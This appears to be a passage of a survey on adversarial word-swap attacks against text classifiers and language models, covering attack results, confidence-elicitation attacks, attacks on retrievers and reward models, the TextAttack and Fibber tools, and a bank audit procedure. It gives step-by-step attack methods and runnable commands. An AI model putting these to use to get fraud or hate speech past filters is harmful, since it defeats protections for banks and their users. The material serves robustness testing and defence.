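| Model and number of parameters | Full film reviews | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | News stories |
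|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million | 80.1% → 4.4% | 88.8% → 12.3% | 90.8% → 53.7% |
| T5, 3 billion | 91.5% → 32.6% | 95.0% → 15.6% | 91.9% → 72.7% |
| OPT, 125 million | 86.2% → 66.4% | 88.1% → 74.1% | 81.5% → 60.4% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 94.3% → 80.2% | 96.6% → 78.7% | 94.6% → 77.5% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 94.7% → 82.4% | 96.3% → 81.2% | 93.4% → 76.9% |

The largest OPT model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The attack succeeded less often against the largest model than the smallest on full reviews (15% versus 23%) and news stories (18% versus 26%), but more often on film-review sentences (19% versus 16%). The smallest OPT model is about the size of BERT, so a model doesn't need to be large to keep this attack's success rate low.

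The gap between T5 and the other two families is much wider. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust to synonyms, but a gradient attack can also fail because the gradients poorly predict which swaps will work. Their own results give some support for this explanation. Adding a classification head to the smallest OPT model raised the attack's success rate on full reviews from 23% to 32%, and they suggest that the head makes it easier for the attack to find the best direction. For models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, the head changed the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Running a query-based search such as TextFooler on the same models would help show whether OPT and Llama are more robust or just harder to attack with gradients.

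The attack usually changed more than one word. Against the larger Llama model, it replaced about 9% of the words, or roughly two in a 20-word sentence and 19 in a 215-word review. Some of the results are barely readable. In one restaurant review, "Fried pickles were good" became "Fried marinated were good", and "messed up 2 orders" became "eventhough up 2 orders". Yang and colleagues' four measures don't include human ratings of whether the altered texts kept their labels.

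Common ways of reducing the computing resources needed to run or train a large model had little effect on how often attacks succeeded. Storing the weights of two models with 4 bits per number instead of 16 changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions for many tasks, didn't reliably make models harder to fool. It raised the success rate of attacks on the 3-billion-parameter T5 from 64% to 75% on film reviews.

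A later test seems to contradict that last result. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) report in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* that TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5, the instruction-tuned version of T5, and that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa. But Flan-T5 labelled only 35% of the unaltered texts correctly, on a task where guessing would get about half of them right. That low accuracy suggests a fault in the setup. If a model gives nearly every text the same label, word swaps will seldom change it. In one of the RoBERTa tests, the attack had only seven correctly labelled texts to target. An attack that succeeds 35% of the time would still fail on all seven about one time in 20.

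### Five Arabic models of similar design

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) show in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* that pretraining can matter as much as size. They tested five BERT-type classifiers, not large language models, on whether tweets were positive or negative. The classifiers had learned from different collections of text before training on the same labelled tweets.

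One attack replaced the most influential words with suggestions from AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT. The other replaced conjunctions and other linking words with near-equivalents. The table shows accuracy.

| Classifier | Before | After AraBERT's suggestions | After conjunction swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 81% | 36% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 60% | 97.5% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 71% | 73.5% |
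| mBERT | 87% | 48% | 83% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 50% | 55% |

AraBERT was the most robust model when words were replaced with its own suggestions but the least robust in the conjunction test, which hardly affected MARBERT. A single robustness score would hide this difference. AraBERT may have had an advantage in the first test because the replacements were words it already predicted for those positions.

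The attack with AraBERT's suggestions changed much more than a single word. For four of the five classifiers, the edit distance between the original and altered texts was 64% to 82%, so the correct label for some of the altered tweets may have changed. The conjunction swaps are more convincing, since one of them replaces one Arabic word for "who" with another.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret. Alajmi and colleagues convert the cosine into an angle, so a score of 0.5 means two embeddings are at right angles, as those of unrelated sentences might be. The conjunction swaps scored only 0.50 to 0.52 with the Universal Sentence Encoder but 0.93 to 0.96 on a separate cosine measure, so the encoder probably measured the similarity of these Arabic sentences poorly.

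Adversarial training raised MARBERT's accuracy under AraBERT's suggestions from 60% to 84%. AraBERT's accuracy under conjunction swaps rose only from 36% to 49%.

### Attacking a model that hides its scores

TextFooler and similar attacks follow small changes in probability, which they can't do if a model returns only text. Older label-only attacks don't need probabilities but take many queries. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get a substitute for the missing probability by asking the model how confident it is. The attack works as follows:

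1. Prompt the model for several guesses at the label, and then for its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest".
2. Give each guess one point, plus one to five points for its confidence. A label's share of all the points serves as its probability.
3. Choose up to five words of the text at random, and look up synonyms for them in the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses.
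4. Try the synonyms one at a time. Keep a swap if it lowers the estimated probability of the correct label, and continue until the label changes or the words run out.

Suppose a model makes three guesses about a message: fraud with the highest confidence, fraud with medium confidence and harmless with low confidence. Leaving out a small constant that Formento and colleagues add, fraud gets 6 + 4 = 10 points and harmless gets 3, so the estimated probability of fraud is 10/13, or 0.77. After the attacker swaps a word, the guesses are fraud with medium confidence, fraud with low confidence and harmless with medium confidence. Fraud now gets 4 + 3 = 7 of the 11 points, or 0.64. The label is still fraud, but the attacker can see from the lower probability that the swap helps.

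Formento and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using film-review sentences, news stories and yes-or-no questions. They report that it succeeded more often than SSPAttack, a leading label-only method, with fewer queries and higher similarity scores. Both models classified the texts from a prompt, without fine-tuning on the task, so prompting doesn't remove the weakness either.

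The method assumes that the attacker can ask the model how confident it is. A fraudster who sends messages to a bank's filter doesn't control the prompt, and may learn only whether each message passed. The fraudster could run the search on another copy of the same model, but would have to know which model the bank uses and guess the bank's prompt. Formento and colleagues expect more systems to display confidence levels, because these help people decide which answers to trust. A medical system that shows doctors its confidence could also reveal it to an attacker.

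Randomness in a language model's output can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Many systems choose at random among the likely next tokens, so the same text can get different labels. Suppose a model gives a wrong label once in 1,000 tries, whatever the wording. A search that submits 1,000 variants of each text would then find a "successful" swap for 63% of texts. Formento and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, close to zero. Testers who can't do that should submit each successful variant several times, along with the original.

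### What a guarantee costs

Randomized smoothing can certify a language model's robustness even if the model's weights are secret, because it needs only the model's answers. *CluCERT* (2025) applies this approach to GPT-3.5, an old model by then. It draws synonyms from WordNet, embeddings and specialist word lists, and generates 1,000 altered copies of each text. It reports the share of texts with a guaranteed correct answer for different numbers of changed words.

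Roitman estimates that large models take half a second to five seconds per answer. At that rate, classifying all 1,000 copies of a single text one after another would take between eight and 83 minutes. That is far too slow for an email filter, although running many copies at once would shorten the wait. Testing every single-word swap directly is quicker, but a 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 160 variants, which would still take at least 80 seconds.

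### Single swaps in models that score text

Some language models produce a score instead of a label. A retriever finds passages that may answer a search query, a reranker orders them, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained. An operator can turn any of these scores into a label by setting a threshold.

The single-swap test in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* counts any rise in score as a failure, which is much easier to cause than a change of label. For example, a swap that raises a score from 0.10 to 0.11 changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those two scores.

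In the paper's main test, an attack succeeds only if it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. At each step, the attack replaces one word or word piece with a suggestion from a masked language model and keeps the 16 best versions. The averages in the table count an unsuccessful attack as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Scoring model | Attack success rate | Average steps | Average steps after adversarial training |
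|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT, 110 million parameters) | 100% | 34 | 44 |
| Reranker (Qwen3, 0.6 billion) | 94% | 88 | 116 |
| Reward model (Llama 3.2, 3 billion) | 99% | 49 | 83 |

These are many more changes than the attacks on film reviews needed, partly because an irrelevant passage starts with a score far below those of the passages it has to outrank, whereas many reviews start close to the threshold. The step counts therefore don't show that a scoring model would resist a single swap in a borderline text.

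The altered passages can also become more relevant to the query. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the original passage is about trees. After 113 swaps, the passage ranks first, but it now mentions coffee twice and describes rats that crave it. It still doesn't answer the question, but a higher score is reasonable.

Larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. The paper also tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model trained on 26 million pairs of answers. The same attack took an average of 111 steps against the version with 1 billion parameters, 180 against the one with 3 billion and 118 against the one with 8 billion.

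The paper tested an attack that scrambles letters and words on a retriever that had already had adversarial training. The attack succeeded 9% of the time with a search of up to 128 steps, and 78% with a wider search of up to 512 steps. The larger search scores up to 256 versions per step, or up to about 131,000 per text. A large language model that takes half a second per answer would need about 18 hours to process that many one at a time. Testers will be tempted to use a smaller search on expensive models, which would make those models look more robust than they are.

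### Asking a language model for synonyms

Large language models can also write the substitutions. Unlike a synonym table or a masked language model, they can follow an instruction to choose a word that keeps the meaning of a particular sentence.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, built such an attack, called LLM-Attack, against BERT:

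1. Rank the words as TextFooler does, but replace each with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting it.
2. Starting with the most important word, prompt ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese language model, for 15 synonyms that would preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar, with the closest first.
3. Discard synonyms that are a different part of speech, are too far from the original in a table of embeddings, or give the sentence a similarity score below 0.9.
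4. Submit the remaining versions to BERT. If the label doesn't change, move on to the next word, up to a limit of 40% of the words.

The program never changes pronouns or names. BAE had no such rule, and in one review it turned the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" into "Stupid Teenagers I Died". Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler and BAE twice, once with their original rules and once with LLM-Attack's stricter ones. The table shows the attack success rates.

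| Attack | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original rules | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, stricter rules | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original rules | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, stricter rules | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under the same rules, LLM-Attack beat BAE but not TextFooler. TextFooler normally tries up to 50 candidates per word, so it may simply have had more chances.

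Two people then judged the altered texts. They gave the correct label to 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, compared with 90.2% of the unaltered ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's. All these percentages fit 92 judgements per attack, such as two people each rating 46 texts. If so, LLM-Attack's lead over TextFooler on correct labels is ten judgements and could partly be chance, but the difference in how often they suspected a computer is too large to be explained that way.

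Multiplying the success rates by the shares of correct labels suggests that LLM-Attack finds real errors on about 23%, 48% and 38% of texts in the three collections, compared with about 25%, 60% and 52% for TextFooler under the stricter rules. TextFooler therefore seems to find at least as many real errors, although more of its successes are invalid. LLM-Attack's clearest advantage is that its texts look natural.

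The language model also makes the attack slower. TextFooler looks up its candidates in a table almost instantly, while LLM-Attack needs one answer from the language model for each word it tries to replace. In a 20-word sentence, the 40% limit allows eight words, so Roitman estimates that the answers take between 4 and 40 seconds. A 280-word review could need more than 100 answers. Queries to the target classifier don't increase, since the ranking still takes one query per word and each word has at most 15 candidates.

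### Letting the language model revise the text

A language model can also do more of the search itself. In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), a program has a language model repeatedly revise a text to get it past a hate-speech classifier, and stops after 25 consecutive steps without a valid change. All the models tested had high success rates, and Mistral 7B had the best balance between a high success rate and small changes to the text.

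This kind of loop is easy to build because the language model needs no synonym table or grammar checker. The program submits each revision to the target classifier, returns the result to the language model and asks for another revision. But the language model may change several words at once or alter the meaning, as GPT-4-turbo did when it added details to invented stories. To test only single-word changes, the program must compare each revision with the original and reject any that differs by more than one word.

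### Testing current models

Newer models have replaced most of the large models in these tests. T5, OPT, the first Llama models, GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM-Pro are several generations old. Llama 3 and Mistral 7B are more recent but small. The word-swap results also don't cover models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might correctly treat "wire" and "bank" as making no difference to the label, but its reasoning might also lead it to change the label.

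A stronger language model should also suggest better synonyms than ChatGLM-Pro did, so the validity figures from 2023 may understate what an attacker can do now. The cost may have changed too.

Comparing a fine-tuned BERT classifier directly with a current language model would take fairly little computing time. Five hundred sentences of 20 words, with eight approved synonyms for each word, would give 80,000 single-word variants. At half a second each, the language model would label them all in about 11 hours. People would first have to check the synonyms in context, and the tester would have to repeat any swap that changed a label. Including some edits that should change the label would show whether the larger model is also better at changing its label when it should.

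## Open-source testing tools since 2018, and who can use them

Free software now includes most of the attacks described so far. Until 2020, each attack usually had its own code, and researchers who wanted to compare two attacks often had to rewrite one from an incomplete description. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) put 16 published attacks into one Python library of the same name. By August 2026 the library listed 21, including TextFooler, BAE, CLARE and HotFlip.

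### An attack in four parts

TextAttack builds every attack from four parts:

- The **transformation** proposes changes to a text, such as replacing a word with its neighbours in a table of embeddings.
- The **constraints** reject proposals that break a rule, for example on grammar, similarity or the number of changed words.
- The **goal function** decides whether an altered text has fooled the classifier, and scores how close it came if it hasn't.
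- The **search method** chooses which altered texts to submit and which to develop further.

In the toy attack on "urgent wire transfer", the transformation generated "pressing", "immediate" and "urgency" as replacements for "urgent". A part-of-speech constraint removed "urgency". The goal function scored the other two by the fraud probability the filter assigned, and the search method kept "pressing" and moved on to "wire".

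The parts of an attack are interchangeable. A researcher can keep TextFooler's transformation and constraints but change the search method. Yoo and colleagues used this approach to separate the effect of the search method from that of the transformation and constraints. Changing only the goal function turns TextFooler into an attack on translation software.

For a published attack, the parts come already assembled as a "recipe". This command runs TextFooler on 100 film-review sentences:

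```
textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100
```

The library downloads a trained BERT classifier and matching sentences, so users don't need to supply their own. They can also type in sentences, load a classifier from Hugging Face's public collection, or write a short Python file that connects the library to a private classifier.

Copying commands without understanding them can produce misleading results. One example in TextAttack's instructions is supposed to attack a classifier that detects duplicate questions, but the command loads a model trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A user who runs it will get a plausible success rate for the wrong task.

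### Limiting the attack to one word

TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints* page describes a setting called `max_num_words`, which limits how many words an attack may change. Setting it to 1 gives a single-word test. The following command adapts one from the library's instructions, which allows two changes:

```
textattack attack --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 400 \
 --search-method beam-search^beam_width=1 --transformation word-swap-embedding \
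 --constraints repeat stopword max-words-perturbed^max_num_words=1 \
   embedding^min_cos_sim=0.8 part-of-speech \
 --goal-function untargeted-classification
```

Adding a one-word limit to TextFooler without changing its search method would make a classifier look more robust than it is. In the toy example, TextFooler's search uses its one change to replace "urgent" with "pressing", which doesn't get the message past the classifier. Beam search scores all the permitted swaps at every position before choosing one, so it finds "urgent cable transfer", which does get past.

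The limit in the command above compares each altered text with the original and rejects it if too many words differ. TextAttack also has a version that stops proposing changes once the attack has changed the maximum number of words. Either works for a single-word test, but a percentage limit doesn't, because 10% of a 40-word message is four words.

The library reports at most one successful change per text, so it measures the attack success rate but not flip capability (κ) or single-word robustness (ρ), which require counting every successful change.

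### Different recipes, different rules

Each recipe uses the constraints of the paper it comes from, and these constraints vary greatly. The table shows some of the settings that Morris and colleagues published with the library in 2020.

| Recipe | Limit on changed words | Required similarity between whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | None | 0.936, but no check on texts under 15 words |
| BERT-Attack | 40% | 0.2 |
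| Genetic attack | 20% | None, but limits on word distance and fluency |
| HotFlip | Two words | None, but a word similarity of at least 0.8 |
| PWWS | None | None |
| Particle swarm | None | None |

A threshold of 0.2 will reject almost nothing, since even swapping in a random common word usually leaves the similarity score above 0.8. BAE's threshold is much stricter, but the recipe skips the check on short texts, so a tester who runs it on phone messages may wrongly assume that every message was checked.

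The library's developers advise against comparing unmodified recipes, and they warn users to check the quality of the altered texts. Running a recipe may also not reproduce the original paper's result. The table compares the published success rates of attacks on BERT with those Morris and colleagues got using the library.

| Attack and texts | Original paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, film-review sentences | 86.7% | 88.7% |
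| TextFooler, full film reviews | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler, news stories | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| BAE, film-review sentences | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| Particle swarm, inference pairs | 78.9% | 91.8% |

Some of the differences have known causes. For example, the library's particle swarm attack has more synonyms to choose from than the original did, and the library attacks its own trained models instead of the original classifiers. The 100% figure for full film reviews comes from only 100 texts.

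### Other tools

Airbnb's Artificial Adversary is older and simpler. A developer created it during a 2018 internship to test classifiers of user-written text. Its instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *artificial-adversary* page reproduces, show a scam message in which "US DOLLARS" becomes "US DoLars" and the "l" in "Scamland" becomes a capital "I". Most of the program's eleven kinds of change affect spelling, spacing or punctuation, but one replaces words with synonyms and another adds innocent words, as spammers did in the early 2000s.

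Artificial Adversary makes random changes and then checks whether the label has changed. It doesn't search for the most damaging change, so it is closer to Hummel and colleagues' preset edits than to TextFooler. It has no setting for changing exactly one word. Instead, the user sets the probability that each word is altered, normally 0.3. At 0.05, if the program picks words independently, a 20-word message has a 38% chance of exactly one altered word, a 36% chance of none and a 26% chance of more than one.

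OpenAttack, released by researchers at Tsinghua University in 2020, is the closest alternative to TextAttack. It included 15 attacks at release and works in English and Chinese. It sorts attacks by the access they need to the classifier (gradients, scores, labels only or none), which is convenient for a tester who wants to imitate an outsider.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, which lets developers write tests for specific abilities, such as handling negation. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as replacing one person's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the prediction a particular way. CheckList can therefore catch a classifier that ignores "not", which an attack program would count as robust. But its tests cover only the cases the developer thinks of. TextAttack includes a recipe, based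 on CheckList's invariance tests, that changes contractions and names.

LangTest, from the healthcare software company John Snow Labs, runs ready-made tests on language models and classifiers, including tests for robustness and bias. The user sets a minimum pass rate for each test, which suits a company that wants to check every new version of a classifier automatically. However, passing a test of random typing errors is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand an attacker who searches for changes that fool it.

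| Tool | Main purpose | What it needs from the classifier | Searches for damaging changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | Running and comparing published attacks | Scores for most attacks, gradients for some | Yes |
| OpenAttack | Much the same, in two languages | From gradients down to nothing, depending on the attack | Yes |
| Fibber | Rewriting sentences and scoring their quality | Scores; gradients for some methods | Yes |
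| Artificial Adversary | Testing filters against disguised spam | A label | No |
| CheckList | Testing specific abilities | Predictions | No |
| LangTest | Repeated checks before release | Predictions | Mostly no |

### Which tools still work

TextAttack has not been abandoned, though its development seemed to slow for a while. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no changes to TextAttack's code between July 2024 and April 2025, and listed 72 open issues. The project's *Releases* page shows that the developers had switched off some automatic tests in version 0.3.10 because of computing problems. But version 0.3.11 carries an attestation dated 14 August 2026, which is a signed record that the files came from the project's own publishing system. The attestation doesn't mean that anyone has checked the code, and the developers still label TextAttack "alpha".

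Artificial Adversary's last recorded change was in January 2022, and one of the software lists that include it marks it as no longer maintained, although it is still under active development according to its instructions. Its methods are simple enough that a programmer could rewrite them if the code stopped working.

Fibber is harder to get running. Its latest version, 0.4.0, dates from June 2022, and the Data to AI Lab at MIT tested it on Python 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, none of which still gets security updates. It also requires Java and two large machine-learning libraries. An early version dropped TextAttack as a required component because the two needed conflicting versions of other software. The example code on the package page won't run as written because it lacks a comma. Setting up the demonstration takes about an hour on a high-end graphics card and needs 20 GB of graphics memory. Another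 demonstration runs in a web browser without installation.

### Where to find SP-Attack and SP-Defense

Chandler writes that SP-Attack and SP-Defense are in a package that anyone can download for free, but doesn't name the package. The code is probably in Fibber, although Fibber doesn't use either name. Its release notes for version 0.4.0 list an attack called SAPStrategy and a defence called SAPDStrategy. In the thesis that also introduces Fibber, Xu calls the method a "single-word adversarial perturbation attack", which would explain "SAP".

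The code's documentation supports this. Data to AI Lab's *fibber.defense_strategies.sapd_strategy module* page lists one function that changes words by gradient, one that changes them at random and one that inserts words from a special list, the same three methods SP-Defense uses. The lab's *fibber.paraphrase_strategies.sap_strategy module* page lists a function that builds candidate sentences from a sentence and a target word, as SP-Attack does when it tries a powerful word in each position.

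A user would have trouble working this out, because Fibber's introduction doesn't list either method among its strategies, and the description of SAPStrategy says that it returns the original sentence unchanged, which is apparently leftover template text. The release is also about a year and a half older than the first public version of Xu and colleagues' paper, so the code may not match the published method. Anyone trying to reproduce the paper's success rates should first compare the settings, such as the 50 words that SP-Attack tries and the similarity threshold of 0.8.

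A developer who wants only the basic test could write it without Fibber, using a short loop that tries 50 chosen words in every position of a sentence. Finding the most powerful words takes longer, but even guessed words would reveal some weaknesses.

### How to run an audit

To test how easily one changed word gets a scam message past its filter, a bank should start with recent messages it didn't use to train the filter. Fraudsters reuse the same text with small changes, so the bank should remove near-copies before drawing a random sample. Otherwise one scam sent in 50 versions could dominate the result.

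The examples in TextAttack's instructions use 10, 20 or 100 texts, enough to check that the software works but too few for an audit. If an attack succeeds on 30% of texts, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points with 10 texts, 9 with 100 and 4.5 with 400. The bank therefore uses 400 fraudulent messages that its filter stops and 400 harmless messages that it lets through. It measures the two groups separately because a swap that stops an honest payment is a different problem from one that lets fraud through.

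The bank should write down the rules before it runs any attack. For this audit, the program may replace one word with a synonym from an approved list, but it may not change links, names, amounts or account numbers. Any similarity threshold should be based on human ratings. The same rules must then apply to every classifier and every later test.

Suppose the search finds a successful swap for 120 of the 400 fraudulent messages, or 30%. People then read the altered messages mixed with unaltered ones, without knowing which were altered, and decide whether each is still a scam that could work. If 90 of the 120 pass this review, the confirmed success rate is 22.5%. To avoid missing swaps that would have passed, the bank can save several successful swaps for each message and have people review them all.

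The report should give both figures, the number of queries, the rules, some examples and the exact software version. The version matters because TextAttack results from before and after certain bug fixes aren't comparable. According to the library's *Releases* page, one bug made it undercount the queries in each attack. Another made it rank the masked language model's least likely words first when picking replacements, which would have weakened attacks such as BAE.

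If the bank retrains the filter, the report should also include the baseline for the new attack success rate. Chandler describes a test in which attacks succeeded 66% of the time against competing methods and 33.7% of the time against the MIT team's system. These figures match the results for BERT on news text in Xu and colleagues, where 66.2% is the rate after training on random swaps. The rate was 82.7% without any defence and 62.7% after training with A2T. The MIT system's reduction is therefore 49 percentage points compared with no defence, 33 compared with random swaps, and 29 compared with A2T.

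### Retraining and retesting

The bank can add the confirmed scams to the training data with the label "fraud". It should also add some edits that change the correct label, so that the filter doesn't learn to ignore decisive words. TextAttack can produce altered training texts with one command, but people need to check them because some are not useful examples of how people write. In the library's examples, "What I cannot create, I do not understand" becomes "What I notable create, I do not understand", and "how the movie could be released" becomes "how the film wo be releases".

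Retraining can also make a classifier less accurate on unaltered text. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 film reviews and then retrained it using TextFooler. The library replaces the original training texts with altered versions and makes new ones at intervals to match the classifier's current weaknesses. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Retraining for longer with misspellings lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only four points, but accuracy under TextFooler was 13.4%. A bank would probably reject the classifier retrained with TextFooler, since most of the bank's messages come from honest customers.

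The bank should retest the filter with new messages and a new search. If it only resubmits the old scams, it will measure whether the filter has memorised them. A new search is needed because retraining can remove one weak spot and create another. Suppose the attack's confirmed success rate on 400 new messages is 14%, compared with 22.5% before. The drop is 8.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so the filter has probably improved, but the improvement could be as small as 3 points. The bank should also check ordinary accuracy and false alarms in the retest.

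### Skill, computing power and access

The libraries have greatly reduced the skill needed to run an attack. TextFooler takes one command to install and one to run, and people who can't program can use Fibber's browser demonstration. Interpreting the results still takes some knowledge. A beginner can easily get a 90% success rate from an attack with loose rules and not notice that many of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing.

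Most word-swap attacks need little computation. TextAttack runs without a graphics processor, though more slowly. TextFooler makes 357 queries per news story. At the speed of the BERT classifier in Zhu and colleagues' test, about 3.6 milliseconds per text, those queries take 1.3 seconds per story, or about 22 minutes for 1,000 stories, plus the time for similarity checks. The genetic and particle swarm attacks are much slower. They took more than four days to process 1,000 full film reviews, so Morris and colleagues used only 100 in some tests. Storing earlier results to avoid repeating queries makes the genetic attack about five times faster.

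The main remaining obstacle for outsiders is access to the classifier. TextAttack needs a function that takes a text and returns an output, normally a score for each label. A bank's own staff can write this function in a few lines of code and run millions of queries without being blocked. A fraudster has to send real messages, sees only the label each one gets, and may be blocked. TextAttack 0.3.9 added support for classifiers that return only a label, which helps when scores are unavailable but doesn't solve the problem of needing many queries.

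An outsider can instead attack a similar classifier and hope the same changes also fool the target. This worked poorly for film reviews that TextFooler altered but well for some universal triggers.

Sometimes the outsider has an exact copy of the classifier, because a company may use a public one from Hugging Face without retraining it. TextAttack can load such a model by name, so the outsider can search with full access to the weights and send only the messages that fool it. A company that uses a public classifier for security should assume that attackers have the weights. Retraining the classifier on private messages would make the attacker's copy match it less closely, though perhaps not by much.

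### Whether open tools help attackers

The strongest reason to publish these tools is that defenders can use them more fully than outsiders can. A bank has its classifier, its scores and thousands of labelled messages, while an outsider usually has none of these. Many organisations also lacked tools of their own. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, and the share may be lower now because the interviews took place before most of the current libraries were well established.

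Artificial Adversary's developers similarly argue that exposing a model to disguised messages before release prepares its operator for the same tricks once the model is in use. This assumes that the operator tests the model and can fix the problems it finds, but a small organisation may neither run the tests nor be able to make the fixes. Even for a careful operator, retraining will help only partly, as it did with SP-Defense.

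Attackers also need less from a tool than defenders do, because a fraudster needs only one message to get past a bank's filter, while the bank has to guard against every message that might. A leaked list of words that fool the filter could be useful for months if the bank rarely retrains it. The libraries save attackers the work of programming methods that were already in published papers.

So far, there is more evidence of attackers using simple tricks than of attackers using these libraries. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues argue from real-world cases that people who get past machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defending against the attacks studied in research. Spammers likewise added innocent words and misspelled suspicious ones long before anyone published a word-swap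 attack on a neural network.

But it is hard to tell from a message how its sender chose the words. A fraudster who used TextAttack to replace "wire" with "cable" would send the same text as one who guessed. Investigators might notice a series of near-identical test messages, but not a search run on a private copy of the classifier. So the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that criminals don't use the tools.

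The documented uses of TextAttack are mostly research, such as Kulal and colleagues' tests of phishing filters. By April 2025, about 3,100 people had marked it as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub, and users had copied the project 414 times, according to Ecosyste.ms. Those figures, like download counts, don't show what anyone used it for.

Publishing the tools seems to do more good than harm. Withholding them would do little to stop a capable attacker, who could program a basic search from the papers or have a language model write one, but it would make testing more expensive for hospitals and small companies. The argument for publishing a list of powerful words for a particular company's filter is weaker, because attackers could use the list immediately and the company could test its filter without making the list public.

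### What official texts ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers common terms for attacks and defences. It classifies word swaps as evasion attacks, in which someone changes the input to a trained model, and discusses adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal proofs as defences. The taxonomy is voluntary, sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify which testing tool to use, so an operator can adopt its terms without running any tests.

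The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its robustness rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It explicitly mentions adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures against them "where appropriate", but it sets no numerical threshold. An audit like the bank's would be useful evidence of compliance, but the article doesn't specify whether one is necessary or sufficient.

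Most fraud filters probably fall outside these rules. The Act lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Ordinary spam filters aren't on the list. If a bank also used its fraud classifier to decide who gets a loan, the exception wouldn't cover that use.

Clinical classifiers are more likely to be covered. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device and an outside body has to assess it before sale. Systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first are also listed as high-risk. A program that only sorts research papers for an evidence review would normally be in neither group, even though a wrong label could eventually affect patients.

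The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, whether a hospital or its supplier tests a classifier for single-word changes depends mostly on other rules, such as those for medical devices, and on what the hospital asks for when it buys the software.
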